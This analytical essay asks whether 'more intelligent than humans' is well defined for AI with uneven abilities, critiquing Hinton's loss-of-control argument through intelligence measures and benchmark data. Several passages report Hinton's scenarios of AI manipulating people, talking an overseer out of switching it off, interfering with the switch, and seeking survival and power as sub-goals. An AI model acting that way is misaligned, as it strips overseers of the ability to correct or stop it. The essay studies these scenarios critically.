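# Whether "More Intelligent Than Humans" Is Well Defined When AI Abilities Are Uneven

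## The claim that smarter beings are rarely controlled by less smart ones

Since the early days of computing, some researchers have worried that people might build machines more intelligent than themselves and then be unable to direct, correct or stop them. The best-known advocate of that worry today is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. These programs underlie current AI and learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hinton argues that AI will become more intelligent than people, and that less intelligent things hardly ever control more intelligent ones, so people will probably lose control of AI.

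Hinton's argument seems to depend on being able to rank humans and machines by intelligence. Current AI systems are hard to rank this way because they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The same system can solve a hard mathematical problem and get wrong a question that most people would find easy. It is therefore unclear whether "more intelligent than humans" describes one thing, several things or nothing definite, and the answer affects how much the argument can establish.

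### Hinton's statements from 2023 to 2026

Hinton left Google in May 2023, partly to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better than anything he and his colleagues could build. The month he left, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that AI systems were already very close to human intelligence and would go well past it.

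On 2 May 2023 he told CNN why this troubled him. Korn, in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*, quotes him as saying that there are "very few examples" of a less intelligent thing in control of a more intelligent one. He tied the remark to two abilities, saying that AI would be good at manipulation, having learned it from people, and that it could program, which would help it get round restrictions. In an interview at that time, reported by Deseret News, he said that once AI is more intelligent than people, it is "not clear we're going to be able to control it".

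Hinton has since changed the wording. On the British radio station LBC in January 2025, he asked for examples of "more intelligent things being controlled by much less intelligent things", according to Heren, in *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*. He added that an adult could get a group of three-year-olds to hand over power by promising them free candy for a week. On the Big Technology podcast, he used "much" twice, asking about a much smarter thing controlled by a much less smart one; the commentary *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* reproduces the exchange. His latest version comes from a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026, where he said there are "not many examples in nature" of a system controlling others more intelligent than itself, as Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’*. He compared human supervisors to a five-year-old in charge of a very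 tough adult, and thought the real gap could be much greater.

The added "much" limits the claim to large differences in intelligence. Many people take orders from a boss who is less clever than they are, so the claim would be hard to defend if it covered small differences too. The limited claim is easier to believe, but it applies to AI only if the gap between AI and people also becomes large.

At an event in New York in May 2026, Hinton guessed that AI would become "much more intelligent than us" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). As evidence, he said that nobody will ever again beat machines at chess or Go, and that AI was making rapid progress in mathematics. He also described how a language model (a system that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it) could improve without its developers collecting new data. The model can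 reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, and the developers can use the contradiction to train it. He compared this to AlphaGo, which overtook human Go players once it began learning from games it generated itself.

In January 2026, Goldberg (2026) reported that Hinton thought smarter-than-human AI likely within the next few decades, but by November Hinton was speaking of a few years. In 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), a Chinese translation of his interview with the American broadcaster PBS, he attributes the change to conversations with people inside the large technology companies. He expects them to build superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, an account of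 another November interview, Kennedy (2026) notes that superintelligence does not exist yet.

### The mother and the baby

When Hinton asked Lazarus in 2023 for cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, he first ruled out Covid because the virus does harm but makes no decisions and is not in charge. The only real exception he knew was a baby controlling its mother. He qualified this example, noting that a mother cannot bear to hear her baby cry and cares a great deal about its welfare, and that the difference in intelligence between them is smaller than the one he expects between AI and people.

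Two years later, Hinton turned the exception into a proposal. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 he called mother and baby "the only model we have" and urged companies to build something like maternal instincts into AI. He told Zhao (2025) that he had held this view for only a few months. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, reports that a year later he said people would not keep control of AI systems by "just outthinking them" and would have to make them care more about people than about themselves.

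A baby probably does not control its mother. Control, in the sense that matters for AI, is the ability to direct, correct or stop another agent. A baby can get its mother to pick it up and feed it, but it cannot overrule her about anything else, so "influence" would be a better word. If influence this slight counts as control, exceptions to Hinton's claim are probably common. Otherwise he has no exception, and he is proposing AI that looks after people who no longer control it. He seems to accept the second reading, since he told PBS that he does not expect people to stay in power with AI following their orders.

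The mother also responds because of what she wants, not because of her intelligence. Hinton said in Toronto that being intelligent and wanting what people want are very different things, so by his own account the outcome depends on the smarter party's aims as well as on the difference in ability.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. AI will become much more intelligent than humans.
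2. Much less intelligent things rarely control much more intelligent ones.
3. So humans will probably lose control of AI.

The first premise is a forecast. The second is a generalisation from cases, and because it includes the word "rarely", it can make the conclusion probable at best. How probable depends on how good the cases are. Hinton gathers them by asking people to think of counterexamples. Lazarus could only say "um", and the host of Big Technology answered "zero". This is thin evidence, because people often fail to recall examples on the spot, and nobody in these conversations made a systematic count of who controls whom among people and animals.

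AI may also be an atypical case, because in nature the less intelligent party did not design the more intelligent one. AI developers choose the training data, test a system before they release it and can keep changing it afterwards. A three-year-old has no such advantages over an adult. Hinton partly accepts this when he says that people might succeed in making AI benevolent because they are still in control. But he also expects a wider gap in intelligence than in any of his examples, which would make AI harder to control than the examples suggest. The generalisation alone does not show which of these differences matters more.

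The claim also rests on an unstated assumption that a system able to escape control would have a reason to do so. Hinton supports this assumption with an argument about sub-goals, the intermediate aims that an agent adopts to reach its main goal. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it continues to exist and has more power, so he expects capable agents to seek both. This argument doesn't apply to a system without goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, is working on AI that would make predictions and give advice but take no actions, and *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* reports that Hinton sees this as a second path to safety. If this worked, people would keep control of a system much more intelligent than they are.

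Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objects to a different part of Hinton's view. In a reply that Lichtenberg quotes, he denies that researchers are creating "beings" and calls language models interactive fiction. He may well be right about experience and consciousness, but neither is part of the three steps above, and a chess program wins without experiencing anything.

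The conclusion is also narrower than the headlines about Hinton suggest, because humans could lose control of AI without dying out. Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has dismissed that figure as unscientific and said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

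When the argument is applied to uneven systems, its most important weakness is the phrase "more intelligent", which must mean the same thing in both premises for the conclusion to follow. Philosophers use the term "equivocation" for an argument that fails because a word changes meaning between premises. For example, someone might argue that a feather is light, and what is light cannot be dark, so a feather cannot be dark. Each premise is true in some sense of "light", but no single sense makes both true.

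Hinton's evidence gives some reason to suspect that his argument uses "more intelligent" in two senses. He cites chess, Go and mathematics to support his forecast that AI will become more intelligent than humans, and he told PBS that AI is already smarter than nearly all mathematicians in their own subject. He cites adults and small children, who differ in almost every ability at once, to support his generalisation that more intelligent beings are rarely controlled by less intelligent ones. If "more intelligent" means "better at chess", the forecast came true long ago and the generalisation is false, since people control chess programs. If it means "ahead in almost everything, as an adult is ahead of a toddler", the generalisation is plausible, but wins at board games are weak evidence for the forecast.

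Hinton has occasionally explained what he means by "more intelligent". In a clip described in Storyboard18's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns real threat not killer robots*, he says that AI will be more intelligent in the sense that a person would lose any debate with it. That is a claim about one ability, and it fits his reply to people who suggest switching a dangerous system off. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he argues that the AI would talk the person in charge of the switch out of using it, and might also interfere with the switch. An argument based on persuasion would need evidence that AI can out-argue the people who oversee it and that winning arguments is enough to escape them, but it would not need a general ranking of minds. The example of the mother and baby supports neither point, because it does not involve debate.

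### Three ways to compare minds

Whether a pocket calculator or an accountant is more intelligent depends on how they are compared. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, points out that the calculator did arithmetic far faster than any person but could not replace an accountant.

People who believe intelligence is a single scale think any two minds can be ranked, as any two people can be ranked by height. Nearly everyone would rank an accountant above a calculator, which suggests they have in mind something broader than speed at arithmetic, though it is hard to say what. Whether a formal definition of intelligence can provide such a scale for very different kinds of minds is a separate question.

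**Dominance** requires less theory. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task considered and better at one or more. This avoids having to decide which tasks matter most, but it often can't be used to rank two systems. A calculator is better than an accountant at long division but worse at advising a client, so neither dominates. The result also depends on which tasks are considered. If they are all arithmetic, the calculator dominates.

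A **weighted index** averages the scores on many tasks, with a chosen weight for each, as a school combines marks in several subjects into a final grade. The accountant ranks higher unless arithmetic gets nearly all the weight. Like a single scale, an index always puts everyone in one order, but that order depends on the tasks and weights its makers choose, and a different choice can reverse it.

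Each method changes Hinton's argument. With a single scale, both premises have a clear meaning only if the scale measures how far apart two minds are, because "much more intelligent" is otherwise undefined. With dominance, the generalisation is most plausible but the forecast is hardest to fulfil, because one remaining human advantage would block it. An AI could then become impossible to control before it was "more intelligent" in this sense. With a weighted index, the forecast may be easy to fulfil, but nobody has measured mothers, babies and toddlers on the same index, so Hinton's examples provide little evidence about how a high score affects control.

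The examples cannot show which of the three methods is right, because an adult is more intelligent than a three-year-old by every one of them. Each method is therefore consistent with the adult being in charge.

### Jagged abilities

The methods disagree about current AI because its abilities are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, which researchers call a jagged profile. The adjective comes from a 2023 study of consultants who worked with AI, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier". AI easily did the tasks on one side of this frontier but could not do those on the other, even though both kinds seemed about equally hard.

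In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher of OpenAI, wrote of "jagged intelligence". His example was a leading language model that could solve complex mathematical problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traced the term's history for the American Dialect Society. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, pointed Karpathy to the study within minutes, and Karpathy admitted that he might have come across the word there.

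Karpathy also contrasted AI with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities, he wrote, are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. If he is right, this helps explain why "more intelligent" seems so easy to use. The three methods nearly always agree when a child is compared with an adult, so speakers don't need to specify which one they mean until they describe a system with uneven abilities. Metz gives the examples of a system that solved five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and of chatbots from the same generation that, a few months later, advised a man to walk to the repair shop where he needed to take his car.

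Particular weaknesses in AI do not last long. Metz reports that by April 2026, many of those that Karpathy and others had listed in 2024 and early 2025 were gone, and the economist Alex Imas said that the valleys in AI's abilities were closing. If they all close, AI will outperform people on every task, and the problem of comparison will disappear. Until then, AI may be superhuman in some of the abilities that matter for control and deficient in others. Hinton's argument therefore depends on two empirical questions. The first is whether a system with uneven abilities can be ranked against people at all, using the same meaning of "more intelligent" in every premise. The second is whether that ranking determines who controls whom, or whether a few particular abilities do, regardless of the system's level in the rest.

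## Whether different minds can be ranked on one scale

To rank people, animals and machines by intelligence, researchers need a definition that does not mention brains, language or school subjects. Many define intelligence as, roughly, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition covers a person, a dog and a chess program. But an agent can succeed at some goals and fail at others, and the definition does not specify how to combine those results into one overall rating. Researchers who accept the definition disagree about whether there is a way to do this without arbitrary choices.

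### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that nobody can rank different minds on one scale. They reject what they call the linear model, which puts narrow programs such as chess engines at the bottom, people in the middle and superintelligence at the top.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument starts from the number of possible goals and environments. An agent may be good at one type of goal in one type of environment and bad at another, so each combination is a separate dimension of ability. A single score requires dividing the possible tasks into types, weighting each type, measuring the agent on each and combining the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no correct way to divide or weight the tasks. One model might give an agent an intelligence of 3.56, they write, but another model,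 about as plausible, will always give a very different result.

Even the list of tasks is hard to draw up fairly. People cannot sense electric fields in water, dodge softballs while hovering or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and almost all human plans would fail in the deep sea. Leaving such tasks out favours humans, but there is no natural way to count every possible task. It is also unclear whether a more ordinary ability such as vision belongs on the list. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and AI researchers have worked on it for decades, yet few people have it in mind when they call someone clever. Including or excluding it could decide how a language model compares with a person.

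Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that AI has "strange intelligence", with a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unfamiliar to people. On this view, a silly mistake does not prove that a system is unintelligent, just as falling for optical illusions does not prove that humans are unintelligent. A high IQ test score also does not prove that a system has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

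They build on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider, whose *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) calls current chatbots "savant systems". These chatbots can work across many subjects, unlike a chess program, and are far ahead of people in some respects, but they have deficits that normal adults don't have. Her examples are from earlier models. GPT-4 scored well above the average human on a range of standardised exams, while chatbots of its generation made up facts and tended to agree with their users' existing beliefs.

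Schneider concludes that AI could become superintelligent without ever having resembled a person. Many writers expect AI to match a normal human across cognitive tasks before it becomes superintelligent, but she points out that developers would have to make chatbots worse at many things to get an exact match, and they have no reason to do that. In that case, anyone waiting for human-like AI as a warning would miss the arrival of superintelligence.

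Even if there were a single scale, a system that rose from below human level to above it would have to pass human level, but it could do so with a very different mixture of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to hikers on different paths who all pass the three-quarter mark before the summit, but they deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a good case that no index is uniquely correct, but that doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. If all plausible indexes put one agent above another, we can rank that pair without choosing an index. They nearly grant this when they write that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. How often indexes agree depends partly on whether abilities rise and fall together. When an agent that is good at one task is usually good at the rest, changing the weights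 makes little difference to the order.

### A formula for universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. They objected that the result of an ordinary intelligence test depends on which problems the testers pick and how they weight them, and therefore on the testers' culture and values. They wanted a measure without this bias that would work for any agent.

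In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the coins and gets a reward if it was right. An environment can reward anything, such as winning at chess or passing an exam, so a single aim of collecting reward can stand for any goal. The agent's universal intelligence is

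Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have the following meanings.

- **π** (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. A person pressing buttons on a keyboard counts as an agent.
- **μ** (mu) is one environment, and **E** is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out more than 1 in total.
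- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.
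- **Υ** (upsilon) is the result.

The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each of infinitely many environments by that environment's weight and adds up the results. The weights shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. Every agent therefore gets one number, which Legg and Hutter claim allows direct comparisons "on a single scale".

Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter think preferring 10 is part of being intelligent. They therefore gave simple environments more weight, so that an agent that expects simple patterns does better on average.

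The formula gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it gets almost no reward outside chess, and chess has a small weight. A basic program that records which actions have brought reward, and usually repeats them, scores higher. Legg and Hutter were much less sure where people would rank. Because the human brain is quite specialised for handling information from the human senses, they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

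Nobody can calculate the answer exactly either, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test from the definition and acknowledged that this was not straightforward. That alone is not a serious objection to the definition, since a quantity can exist even if nobody can calculate it exactly.

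The weights are a more serious problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Simplicity may be a good guide to what comes next in a series, but it doesn't follow that an environment should count half as much towards intelligence for each extra bit in its description. Running a hospital or negotiating a treaty would take so many bits to describe that success at either would add almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter could answer that an agent with a very high score must be good at learning, and so would do reasonably well in many complex environments too. That answer helps with agents near the top of the scale, but not much with comparing two lower-scoring agents that have different strengths.

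### How the reference machine changes the order

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. A program that sorts a list is shorter in a language with a built-in sorting command. Legg and Hutter measured length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many to choose from.

They argued that the choice of reference machine makes little difference, because any machine can imitate any other with a translation program. Switching machines therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits to each description, and for reasonable machines this number is small. But the weights depend exponentially on the description lengths, so a change of 10 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a thousand.

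A toy example with two environments, a simple pattern game and chess, shows how this can affect a ranking. A generalist scores 0.8 in the pattern game and 0.2 at chess, while a chess specialist scores 0.1 in the pattern game and 0.9 at chess. On machine A, the pattern game takes 3 bits to describe and chess takes 10. Machine B has the rules of chess built in, and there the pattern game takes 10 bits and chess takes 3.

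| | Weight of pattern game | Weight of chess | Generalist's score | Specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 1/8 | 1/1,024 | 0.100 | 0.013 |
| Machine B | 1/1,024 | 1/8 | 0.026 | 0.113 |

The agents behave in exactly the same way in both rows, but the order reverses.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that such reversals can be extreme. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. With a different machine in the measure, AIXI can score almost zero. For example, an environment could give no reward ever again after AIXI's first action, but full reward forever after any other first action. If the measure gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

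Conversely, Leike and Hutter showed that for any agent a computer could run, one can choose a machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. The machine gives great weight to an environment that punishes any departure from that agent's behaviour. On one such machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

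Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would exclude them. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to determine which machines are more basic than others by how easily they imitate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that need short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but someone would then have to choose the standard machine without a definition of a natural one.

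The proofs concern worst cases. It seems very unlikely that a person and a thermostat would change places in the ranking if researchers moved from one ordinary programming language to another, and the proofs do not show that they would. An agent that is ahead in nearly all simple environments would probably stay ahead on most machines that anyone would want to use. We can't assume the same for two agents with very different strengths. Legg and Hutter replaced the tester's choice of problems with a choice of machine, which can affect the ranking just as much.

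*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with human-like breadth. It argues that calling a system "general" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks and how often each comes up. Even then, a very small change in this mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as general.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) proposes a single definition that compares humans and AI by how accurately they predict the future and how well they benefit from their predictions. Ranking them on one scale still seems difficult, because a system may predict protein structures very well and people's moods badly, and someone must decide how much each kind of prediction counts.

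Chen does take a useful point about method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A definition that replaces a vague everyday word cannot be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory for its purpose. This suggests that choosing weights to suit a purpose is easier to defend than choosing them by Occam's razor. An employer, for example, can weight skills by what they add to the business without being arbitrary. The purpose of Hinton's argument is to predict who will control whom, so the weights would have to reflect how much each ability helps an agent gain or keep control. But such an index would measure the capacity for control more than intelligence in general. The premise that high scorers rarely submit to low scorers would then be nearly true by definition, and the examples of adults and toddlers would add little support.

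### Two Gemini models on two tests

Weights matter just as much with real scores. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how uneven an AI system is. For each test, the method subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The result is how many standard deviations the model scored above or below the human average. It is capped at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result cannot outweigh the rest.

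The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, illustrate the method with two of the company's 2025 models and two tests. The first test, the AIME, is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. The second, ARC-AGI-1, is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid.

| | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) |
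|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (+1.99) | 41% (−1.02) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (+2.29) | 75% (+0.47) |

Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro is above the human baseline overall depends on how the abilities are weighted. If mathematics gets a share w of the weight and visual reasoning gets the rest, the overall score is 1.99w − 1.02(1 − w) standard deviations, which is above zero only if w is more than about 34%. With equal weights, the model is about half a standard deviation above the baseline. If mathematics gets a quarter of the weight, the model is about a quarter of a standard deviation below it. Neither weighting is obviously unreasonable, and the scores give no reason to prefer one.

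Gemini 3 Pro scores above the average person in the comparison groups on both of these tests, so its weighted average is also higher, whatever the weights. But its lead in visual reasoning is 0.47 standard deviations, so roughly a third of people would outscore it on that test if people's scores followed a bell curve.

Morris and colleagues also calculate a jaggedness index, which is the standard deviation of the model's own scores across the tests:

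J = √( average of (z − z̄)² )

Here z is the model's score on one test in human standard deviations, and z̄ is the mean of its scores on all the tests. With two tests, the index is half the gap between the two scores. It is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model was less jagged, mainly because it had improved more in visual reasoning. The index measures unevenness, not ability, so a system that was equally far below people on every test would score 0.

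The comparison uses baselines from different groups, which weakens both the weights and the index. Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics baseline as expert, while the visual baseline is people in general. The comparison therefore adds a standard deviation among competition mathematicians to one among a much broader group, as if they were the same unit. Most adults would get very few AIME questions right, so against them Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics. It would then need only about 25% of the weight on mathematics to come out above the baseline, and its jaggedness index would rise to about 2.0. Against expert puzzle solvers, Gemini 3 Pro might lose its lead in visual reasoning and no longer dominate.

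Some of the jaggedness also comes from the tests themselves. Full marks would put a system 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on the AIME but only 1.57 above it on ARC-AGI-1, because the average on ARC-AGI-1 is closer to the top. A system with full marks on both tests would therefore have a jaggedness index of about 0.47. Morris and colleagues say they chose these tests to illustrate the method and do not specifically endorse them, so the figures are better evidence of how such comparisons work than of how intelligent the models were.

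### Definitions that rely on dominance

Gemini 3 Pro's two scores suggest a reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel. If an AI system were better than people at everything, we could call it more intelligent even if there were no correct way to weight different abilities.

Well-known definitions of superintelligence rely on this idea or come close to it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's 2014 definition is slightly weaker, since it covers only "virtually all domains of interest". Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote both men as part of the tradition they reject, but neither definition involves averaging or weighting abilities.

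A recent version from economics, *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), models firms that can employ both people and AI. Each worker has a separate score for each productive skill and another for coordination, the ability to work well with others. The paper calls an AI "supercompetent" if it beats every human in every productive domain, and "superintelligent" if it dominates every combination of abilities, including coordination, that a group of people could have on average.

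The difference between these two terms matters because dominance depends on which tasks are on the list. An AI could be better than every living person at coding, writing and every other productive skill and still not dominate people if the list includes coordination. Imas and colleagues think that current AI systems are still fairly poor at coordinating, so the difference also matters in practice.

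If the comparison includes every possible task, no agent dominates another, meaning that none does at least as well on every task and better on some. Leike and Hutter proved this for the full set of computable environments. If two agents behave differently, they choose different actions at some point. One environment leads to that point and then gives full reward forever for the first agent's choice and nothing for the second's. Another does the opposite, so each agent does better in one of the two. For example, the language model that said 9.11 is bigger than 9.9 would beat most people in an environment that rewards that answer.

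Bostrom's phrase "of interest" is presumably there to exclude such silly environments. The restriction is reasonable, but people then have to decide which domains are interesting, which is part of the choice that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call arbitrary.

Whether an AI counts as more intelligent than humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. Good compared his machine with the cleverest person in each activity, a much more demanding standard than the average adult. Beating a group can be harder still. In a model by Imas and colleagues, for example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. Suppose an AI scores 4 at both. It doesn't dominate a coder or a writer, since each is better than the AI at one skill. The model measures a worker's overall productivity with the harmonic mean, a kind of average that heavily penalises a weak skill. By this measure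 the AI scores 4 and each specialist only 1.8, so the AI beats every individual. But a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills, so it scores 5 and beats the AI.

With an ordinary average of the same numbers, the coder scores 5 and the AI 4, which reverses their order. Two people could therefore agree on the skills, scores and weights in a weighted index and still disagree about who is more intelligent, because they combine the scores differently. Dominance avoids this problem. An AI that scored 9.5 at both skills would be ahead of every coder, writer and mixed team by either kind of average.

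One trivial human advantage would rule out strict dominance, which is probably why Bostrom wrote "virtually all". The qualification makes the definition more realistic, but it introduces some of the difficulties with weights. Suppose an AI is ahead in nine domains out of ten, and the tenth is physical skill. Someone could reasonably divide physical skill into ten domains, such as cooking, surgery and climbing, and the AI would then be ahead in only nine out of nineteen. Counting domains therefore gives more weight to whichever abilities people divide most finely. It also treats all exceptions as equal. Losing to people at crossword puzzles and being unable to carry out a plan without help would each count as one exception, but they would hardly matter equally to an argument about control.

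### Clear cases and borderline cases

These objections show that "more intelligent than humans" is vague, but not that it is meaningless. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men clearly are. In the same way, one mind is clearly more intelligent than another if it is ahead under every reasonable choice of tasks, weights and baseline. An adult is more intelligent than a toddler in this sense, although a toddler may be better at picking up the accent of a new language.

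This standard is easier to meet than strict dominance, which requires a system to stay ahead even if one obscure task gets all the weight. If every reasonable weighting of the two tests gave mathematics at least 40%, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be clearly above the baseline despite its poor result on the puzzles. If some reasonable weightings gave mathematics only 30%, the model would be a borderline case. People may disagree about which weightings are reasonable, but they don't need to settle this for a system that is far enough ahead in enough abilities.

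Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore strongest against claims about borderline systems and weakest against Hinton's forecast that AI will be as far ahead of people as an adult is ahead of a small child. If that happens, the choice of index will hardly matter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could still reply that AI will probably never reach that point, because they expect people to keep some strengths as long as human brains and AI systems work in different ways. They consider Schneider's mixture of superhuman abilities and deficits much more likely than a system that outperforms people in virtually all intellectual tasks. But that is a prediction about technology, and an argument about how to weight abilities can't establish it.

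A clear case establishes who is ahead but not by how far, so it is not enough to justify Hinton's word "much". Human standard deviations are a poor measure of distance once a system has passed the best person, as the cap of 3 in Morris and colleagues' method suggests. The most defensible reading of "much" is probably that the system is far ahead in each important ability separately, using a measure that suits the ability, such as the share of games won or the time taken to finish a job. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nowhere near meeting this condition. Hinton's generalisation does not apply to a system like it, because the smarter party in all his examples is ahead in nearly everything.

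## Whether AI test scores rise and fall together

The choice of weights matters less if agents that are good at one task are usually good at the rest, as people tend to be. Several researchers have checked whether this is true of language models, using a method psychologists developed for human test scores.

### How researchers find a general factor

The method starts from a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies it to AI, with a row for each language model and a column for each benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for testing AI.

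1. Put all the tests in the same units. From each score, subtract the models' average on that test, then divide by the standard deviation.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. It is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, 0 if they have no such relationship, and negative if models that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.
3. Find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. This is the first principal component. If all the correlations are positive, all the weights are too, so the sum can serve as an overall score.
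4. Work out what share of all the variation in the table this one sum accounts for.

If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, and there are K tests, the share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With five tests, that gives 20% when r is 0, 60% when r is 0.5 and 100% when r is 1. With four tests the minimum is 25%, so a percentage means little without the number of tests.

Factor analysis is similar to this method, but it first sets aside the variation in each test that is unrelated to the other tests, such as variation due to luck. Researchers often call the result of either method a general factor, although the two can give somewhat different percentages for the same table.

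### The human general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The correlation between different tests averages about 0.45 to 0.50, and a single general factor, known as g, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. g also helps predict how well people do at school and at work.

Psychologists widely accept g as a summary of scores but disagree about whether it causes them. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern from a single mental capacity, such as an efficient brain, that would make someone good at everything. The pattern could exist without such a capacity. If each test draws on many small abilities, and any two tests share some of them, the scores will correlate. Abilities may also help one another develop, as when a child with a large vocabulary learns more from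 books. The researcher Rogier Kievit, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Abilities Seem to Reinforce Each Other in Adolescence*, said the meaning of the g-factor is "still very much up for debate".

A stock-market index is a similar kind of summary. It rises when most share prices do, but it doesn't cause them to rise. The dispute about causes hardly matters for ranking people on tests they have already taken, but it matters more for predicting how a person or AI system will do on an untested task.

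### How strong the factor is in language models

The best-known early study is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They began with 3,862 models from a public website, many of them near-copies, and kept 591 that were reasonably distinct. They used 12 tests of mathematics, commonsense reasoning, reading and factual knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation.

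Both figures are higher than the usual human ones, but the tests were more alike than those in a full human intelligence test. None measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and three of the knowledge scores correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test. The verbal parts of a standard human IQ test are a fairer comparison, and their average correlation with one another is 0.55 to 0.60.

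Ilić and Gignac had planned to use a statistical model with four narrower factors below the general one, but it produced negative variances, which are impossible. After exploring the data, they settled on a model with a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. That choice affects the exact figure of 66%, but not the high correlations.

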